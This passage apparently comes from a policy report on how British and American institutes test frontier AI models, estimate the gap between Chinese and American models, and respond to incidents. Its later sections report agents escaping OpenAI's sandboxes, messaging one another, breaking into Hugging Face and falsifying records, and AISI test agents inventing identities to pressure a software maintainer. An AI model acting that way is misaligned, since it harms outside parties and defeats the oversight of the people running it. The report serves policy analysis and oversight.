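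Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and quoted it to a committee of MPs the same day. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also gave AISI the job of publishing proposed international standards. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter, because Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and a cyberattack he believed AI had assisted had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Still, the institute's advice reached the top of government quickly, unlike the horizon-scanning papers that Jon Day reviewed.

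Companies have used the results to repair their safeguards. Beaumont, then AISI's director, reports in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours suggests that the companies' defences improved, but the companies were also adding protections of their own. Beaumont's figure of 62,000 vulnerabilities from tests with the security company Gray Swan probably counts successful attacks, many of which would have exploited the same flaw.

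Parliament has found it harder to get AISI's attention. Kyle, then science secretary, promised in 2025 to keep both Houses informed about the institute's work. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm its request for a meeting. MPs have no other obvious way to question unpublished results, so such a delay makes it harder for them to check whether ministers are using those results well.

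In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as treading a delicate path as demands for regulation grew. The difficulty comes from its legal position. AISI needs the goodwill of companies whose models it may have to call dangerous, and if a company withdraws access, the institute loses the evidence it would need to object, whatever its staff and budget.

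### Institutes in other countries

Several other governments have set up similar bodies, and in November 2024 ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Canada, Kenya and the European Union, launched a network to compare their work. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests of cybersecurity. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the participants were mainly studying the test methods, because earlier exercises had found that small changes in method could greatly alter the results. For instance, two institutes that set different token limits could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices, and Britain signed separate statements on cooperation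 with Australia and Germany that spring and summer. These arrangements do not give members a right to test a foreign company's model. AISI's closest partner has been the American institute, and in April 2024 the two agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

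## The US evaluation centre and the gap between American and Chinese models

CAISI, AISI's American partner, also needs companies' consent to test their unreleased models. Since 2025 its job has also included measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones. It can do most of that work without permission because the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, or trained parameters.

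The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), he shifted its work towards national security and foreign models. The administration's AI Action Plan then directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

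The centre's third name echoes an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The centre's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to test American and foreign systems for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping with biological or chemical weapons, and to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign ones. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That duty gives it some reason to find American AI ahead, so its choice of tests deserves scrutiny.

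In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that evaluators can test models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings, and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It has published few of them, and its public assessments since June 2025 have all focused on Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison.

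The centre still publishes some work, although ABC News has reported that it stopped publishing its research. NIST lists a recent draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. But the newest model assessment on the list is from September 2026.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first assessment of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the largest differences in software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material.

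Lutnick summed up the report as showing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores support this for cyber tasks but not for everything else. CAISI reprinted many of them that December, when it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that Moonshot AI had released in November:

| Benchmark, with scores in per cent | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
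| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 was almost level with GPT-5 on general knowledge. It also beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six of the eight benchmarks in the full table. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, although Kimi scored nearly 14 points higher on CVE-Bench.

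Neither report converted these differences into months, so they were hard to use for policy. An official who learns that a rival scores 40 per cent rather than 73.5 still doesn't know how long the lead will last.

### From scores to months

CAISI published its first gap in months on 1 May 2026, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) put this model about eight months behind the American frontier. The calculation borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

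probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Analysts can get from there to a number of months in four steps:

1. They run many models on the same tasks, with the same limits on computing.
2. They find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, and put the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.
3. They plot the best American models against their release dates.
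4. They find when American models reached the Chinese model's score, and count the months from then to the Chinese model's release.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14 (10^(460÷400)), so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, from August 2025.

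The statistical error is small. If American models gained roughly 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters far more. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

### Did CAISI choose tests that favour American models?

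CAISI's results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released that June, show where the difference comes from. The GLM-5.2 figures are from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber puzzles) | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
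| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 99% | 92% | 100% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, but three of those were in mathematics, where every model scored close to the maximum. It lost heavily on the first three benchmarks in the table, two of which CAISI built. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from only some of the tasks, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. A sceptic could fairly say that the eight-month gap depends on a few tests, chosen by an agency whose minister had already declared American dominance.

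CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. That rules out cherry-picking afterwards, but CAISI could still have chosen subjects in which American companies happen to be strong. The better defence is that secret tests expose models whose developers have trained them, deliberately or not, on public questions. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on the public software benchmark but 44 per cent on the secret one, PortBench, while GPT-5.5's score barely changed. PortBench may just be a different kind of task, but it is also closer to what users want, which is help with a program the model has never seen. Results on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation, support the same conclusion.

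CAISI also tried to treat the Chinese models fairly. It first reproduced some of the developers' published results, and it ran the models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2 it used Z.ai's instructions for mathematics questions, without which the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. It also reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found a comparable American model 35 per cent cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

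Eight months therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the gap for unfamiliar, practical work, though DeepSeek's figure of two months may be more accurate for school mathematics or science questions.

### GLM-5.2 and a second opinion from Britain

CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a gap of six months. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which implies a gap of four months.

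One of the cyber tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available marks, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57 per cent.

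AISI tested GLM-5.2 independently. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it, in November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

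The range slightly understates V4 Pro's lag. AISI put the model five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not at the cyber frontier, so V4 Pro's gap there must have exceeded seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and a model may get stuck for lack of either hacking skill or long-range planning. The short-task result seems more reliable, since the matches stayed the same when AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens.

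Both institutes switched off the outer safety filters of the American models they tested, which ordinary customers cannot do. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards, though it never refused to build attacks in CAISI's tests. The practical gap for a criminal is therefore smaller than the measured one, and the Chinese models' lower prices narrow it further. AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

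### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July. This was the most useful timing of any of these assessments, because officials had a result before anyone could download the model. By contrast, CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the weights came out.

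UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

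Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They did not estimate the gap in months, which was sensible because the model's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. That benchmark is also less exact than it looks, since GLM-5.2 had received a different score in CAISI's report earlier that month, 21.4 per cent with a stated error of less than one point.

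The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. This is plausible because American models tend to refuse to build attacks, and a model cannot learn much from refusals. If so, the cyber gap depends partly on how well American companies' safeguards work.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its weights for two weeks. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it needed time to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues still got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts using simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic,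 which sells competing models, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

In a report on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If its score on ExploitBench also more than doubled, GLM-5.3 would score at least 43 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.5 and well below Mythos Preview.

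### Why the published gaps differ

Independent analysts have made similar estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3 scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka used scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

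| Source | Model | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five subjects | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general benchmarks | about 3 months |

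Each estimate in the table concerns a different model, and several use different subjects, so the drop from eight months at the top to three at the bottom does not establish that the gap closed. Raschka's method also leaves out closed models that the public cannot use, such as Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April. Counting it would have moved the frontier forward immediately.

Analysts can also choose different end dates for the gap. A gap measured between two release dates is fixed, while one measured to the present keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. A figure from the week of a Chinese release will therefore be smaller than one from three months later. None of these figures includes what American companies have built but not released.

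Estimates of the gap in cyber ability disagree even when they concern similar models. A gap of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with American models from January or February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was new, but AISI and CAISI had already matched Opus 4.6 with the weaker GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues thought GLM-5.3 belonged with Mythos Preview as a model that could build complete attacks by itself, which would make the gap less than five months, although they did not claim that the two models had equal scores.

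For a government preparing its defences, the date when an ability becomes available to everyone matters more than the average gap between models. AISI's estimate held up well on that measure. In July, AISI said that the most capable open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, but warned that this did not predict when they would match Mythos Preview. Open-weight models could build complete attacks by the end of August, near the early end of the range.

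### Mythos and the federal response

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. It gave the model only to selected defenders, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

The American government reacted in a hurry. According to IFP, the White House formed a task force from several agencies within days, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. Only some agencies could use the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks later.

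This was partly a failure of warning. Mythos Preview did much better at cyberattack than AISI's trends had implied, and nobody in government seems to have known which month such a model would arrive or how large the jump would be.

But the general direction was clear. IFP counts more than a year of warnings that AI was approaching this threshold. The president's budget request for 2027, which officials prepared before Mythos Preview appeared, already included $16 million for work such as rapid testing of frontier models. A more exact forecast would have brought the expected date forward by some months, but officials would still have had to decide which agencies should receive a dangerous model first and which bank executives the Treasury should call. The government could have settled such questions in 2025 without knowing any date, so poor preparation was a larger failure than inexact forecasting.

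There are two reasons not to judge the government too harshly. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI more money, and portraying the government as unprepared helps its case. Anthropic also controlled who received the model, so CISA's exclusion may not have been entirely the government's doing. Still, letting a company decide which agencies can examine a new cyber capability is a gap in preparation, and the White House tried to close it two months later.

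### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for AI models' cyber abilities. The group is led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the heads of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and two White House offices.

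The order also asked for a voluntary scheme with three parts:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building would be covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- They and the government choose those partners together.

Had the last two parts applied in April, the government would have had Mythos Preview before the Glasswing partners did. Under another section, CISA was to help federal agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models for their defence. A further provision prevents the order from being read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval.

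The scheme covers only cyber abilities, so a model dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. It offers no early access to Chinese models, whose developers are unlikely to submit them to an American intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not be able to tell in advance whether a model qualifies, because the criteria are classified.

The same secrecy makes the order's results hard to judge. The deadline for the benchmarks passed on 1 August, but outsiders cannot see the tests, the threshold or the scores. If the NSA set its threshold too high, only people with security clearances could notice. CAISI, by contrast, published full tables for GLM-5.2, which anyone can criticise.

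Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It appears to be the task force in which the Director of National Intelligence works with six frontier developers, whose role is more coordination than measurement. Testing is still needed, and CAISI has few people to do it.

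### What the centre can afford

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

IFP estimated what the centre would need under two plans:

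| Plan | Cost a year | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | $26 million | Basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for critical risks, and some research on foreign use of AI |
| Fully equipped | $84 million | All the tasks in the AI Action Plan, including frequent testing and close work with intelligence agencies |

The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, almost exactly the amount in the limited plan. IFP reached its figures by costing each task, consulting evaluation organisations and comparing staff numbers with AISI's. The larger figure is plausible, given that Britain's latest addition to AISI's funding was worth about $161 million. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to testing as Britain does. This comparison is weaker, because a model costs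 the same to test in a large country as in a small one.

Funding also affects how much the centre can help the intelligence agencies. Under the limited plan, IFP expects CAISI to have little capacity to suggest what those agencies should collect on foreign AI projects. A fully equipped centre could work with them regularly. Staff who have tested a Chinese model know which questions the tests left open, such as how many chips its developer used or whether a stronger version exists, and the agencies might be able to answer them from secret sources.

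### The intelligence agencies' own analysis

US intelligence agencies publish very little of their analysis of AI. In the *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This judgement includes no estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones, so it can't be compared with CAISI's estimate of eight months or AISI's of four to seven.

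Some of the intelligence agencies' cooperation with CAISI is public. NIST lists the intelligence community among the centre's partners in developing and running evaluations, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, takes part in tests of American models. The NSA's new role under Executive Order 14409 goes further, because an intelligence agency now decides which commercial models deserve special handling. Unlike American analysts in the 1940s, who had to work out what a foreign government was hiding, the NSA's analysts can examine American models directly if the companies agree, and can download many of the Chinese ones. They cannot download models that Chinese developers have trained but not released.

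## Security incidents: what governments learned in July 2026

Governments can find it almost as hard to track unreleased domestic models as foreign ones. In July 2026, a prototype that OpenAI had built only for internal research led an attack on another company, which noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Later that month, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. Both cases test how quickly a government learns that an AI system has done something its operators did not intend.

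### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some usual safeguards switched off. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. Some of the agents were given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to cheat, got round the controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

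On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and notices unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the cyber test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down |
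| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and begin exchanging messages by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its own agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack, and clear evidence of a serious breach six days before it. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that agents were communicating with one another. Its staff had collected the necessary information, but no warning reached anyone who would have stopped the tests.

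The US government seems to have learned of the attack before OpenAI recognised its own part in it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. The FBI could therefore have known of an attack by about 19 July without knowing that an American company's test had caused it. This could have been dangerous, because officials might respond very differently to an attack they believed was a foreign intelligence operation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson later said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it gives no date for that communication.

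Testing before release would not have given a government earlier notice, because the internal prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days on its premises and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. About 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

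METR found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored their test. Hugging Face had thought they were trying to get the answers. Agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Even small falsifications matter because investigators depend on such records to reconstruct an incident.

METR's findings about the agents are fairly strong because it read about 1,300 transcripts that included their unedited reasoning. But it relied heavily on AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable", to analyse this material. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier signs from training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove confidential information, although METR said it had disclosed every removal important to its conclusions.

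METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. AISI faces the same problem when it depends on companies' goodwill. The public still had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account to judge whether its managers had acted responsibly.

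On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted online. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing; the company had publicly disclosed 27.

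If the allegation is right, an investigation with legal powers found about three times as many incidents as the company had volunteered. But that total came four months after the attack, and it depends on what counts as losing control. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, who objected that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

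### When AISI's own test went wrong

AISI's incident began on 25 July, during a comparison of two simulated networks. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had acted against a real software project and stopped every run within an hour. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported AISI's account on 6 August.

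| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | AISI's security team |
| From the start of the attack until the operator knew its agents were responsible | 9 days | 3 days |
| When a government knew | The FBI apparently knew of an attack before OpenAI recognised its own role | 28 July, because AISI is part of government |
| From the operator's discovery to the public announcement | 1 day | no more than 9 days |

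AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, as both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from the same run. These proportions are a poor basis for comparing the models because most of the actions were part of one connected line of activity. Some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

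AISI had given the agents open internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack, so this was not a sandbox escape. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to conclude that their task had no legitimate solution, but other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

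AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for this test. General security monitoring caught the agent after three days, when one of its actions happened to look suspicious.

This is harder to excuse because OpenAI had already announced on 21 July that agents in a cyber test had attacked an outside company, and had named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. Four days later, AISI was running that model and a stronger one from Anthropic on the open internet without watching them in real time. AISI is supposed to warn others about such dangers, and it could have suspended its own test as quickly as it did on 28 July.

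Outside experts disagreed about how far to blame AISI. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said more bluntly, "You just don't test without monitoring." Martin's criticism is hard to answer, because monitoring the agents would not have made the test less realistic, as removing internet access might have.

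A state that tests dangerous systems can therefore cause the kind of incident it is trying to prevent, and it needs at least the precautions it would expect of a company. AISI has announced several changes:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.
- Cyber tests will have tighter network controls and real-time monitoring that can block an action.
- Staff will check that each task has a legitimate solution.
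- Test designs will assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions.

AISI is also reviewing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. It plans an independent review by METR, but the two were still settling the scope when AISI published its account. The review will be most useful if it covers AISI's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour, since METR could not examine the equivalent decisions at OpenAI.

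### Who must report an incident

California, New York and the European Union have each written incident reporting into law:

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act (New York), due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
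| AI Act (European Union) | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the emergency office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

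The European deadlines are more specific for companies that follow the Commission's voluntary code of practice. These companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

California's law did not make OpenAI report the attack on Hugging Face, according to the state's own officials. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said it "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois define a reportable incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if all these conditions hold:

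- The model deceives the developer to get round its controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.
- The incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

KQED reported that California's law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That claim seems too broad, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. METR's evidence of falsified records also strengthens the case that agents deceived OpenAI, but it appeared 16 days after Snow's statement. The catastrophe condition would still have been difficult to meet, because California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

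Arnold and Llerena point out that the reporting requirement is circular, because a developer has to know whether an incident reveals a catastrophic risk before it must report it to the state, yet the report is supposed to help officials find that out. They propose requiring short reports on a wider range of unexpected events and more demanding reports only for serious cases. The emergency office replied to criticism that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It is reasonable to exclude stolen passwords, but less reasonable to exclude an unreleased model that attacks another company for days.

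Faster reporting after the attack would have added little, because OpenAI made its announcement a day after recognising its role. A duty to report the discovery of 5 July could have made a difference. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face, and a five-day deadline on 10 July. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

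It is less clear what European law required. The code's five-day deadline appears to apply to a cyberattack by a company's own model, but the prototype was never on the European market. The AI Office also could not enforce the rules until August.

California has not published the number of incident reports it has received. Developers and members of the public file reports through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, must begin publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027. In August the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Even a published total of zero would not show whether companies were complying, because the law defines incidents so narrowly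 that a company could have serious ones and nothing to report.

The incidents have increased support for a broader law. OpenAI opposed a tougher California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but it now wants SB 53 strengthened (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Newsom ordered new safety plans in September (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting and a state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

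### Thefts, breaches and copied models

Governments also want to know about thefts from AI companies, which can take even longer to come to light. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted in January 2026, began copying files in May 2022. According to the Justice Department, he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China. Google discovered the copying in December 2023, about 19 months after it began, which left him plenty of time to pass on the information. Prosecutors charged him the following March.

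OpenAI did not tell the FBI when a hacker got into its internal messaging system in early 2023. The Blaze, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that executives kept the breach from the public because it had not exposed customer or partner information, and that they assumed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024. The assumption may have been correct, but intelligence agencies were better placed to check it.

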